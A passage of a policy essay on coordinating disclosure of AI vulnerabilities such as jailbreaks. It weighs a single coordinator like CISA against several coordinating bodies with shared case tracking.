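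State governments and private groups have also started schemes for sharing vulnerability information, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). A company with a vulnerability to report therefore has more channels to choose from, which makes it easier to choose the wrong one.

The argument for a single coordinator is that it would reduce duplicate work and conflicting deadlines. If CISA, the CERT/CC and Gold Eagle each receive the same jailbreak, three teams may spend time confirming it and send the vendor three deadlines. One coordinator could confirm it once, recognize duplicate reports and set one date. CISA is the obvious candidate because it has legal authority to coordinate disclosure. Guidance it published in July with the NSA and foreign partners also recommends using CISA as an outside coordinator, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance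 on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

A single coordinator would also be a single point of failure. The clearest warning came in 2025, when the CVE program nearly lost its funding, and SC Media reported in 2026 that members of Congress were questioning cuts to CISA's workforce. Trust is another reason to have more than one coordinator. Some researchers, especially those abroad, may not want to report an unfixed flaw to the US government, and the NSA's part in Gold Eagle could deter those who fear that the agency would exploit the flaw before it is fixed. The CERT/CC is somewhat independent of the government because a university runs it, although it depends on federal money.

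Different flaws also need different expertise. AISIRT's staff can judge whether a model's behavior is a security problem, while assessing a biased AI loan adviser requires people who know lending law. A single office could hire both kinds of expert, but it would have to compete with AI companies for them.

Several coordinators, with one in charge of each case, would probably work better. They would need a common case number, a way to see whether another body has already opened a case, and a rule for who leads. Much of the technical groundwork exists. FLARE-AI and VINCE-NT both support the same standard for security advisories, and the CERT/CC's Vultron protocol would let different organizations' software track one case together. There is still no rule for who leads, and setting one depends more on agreement between the agencies than on new software.
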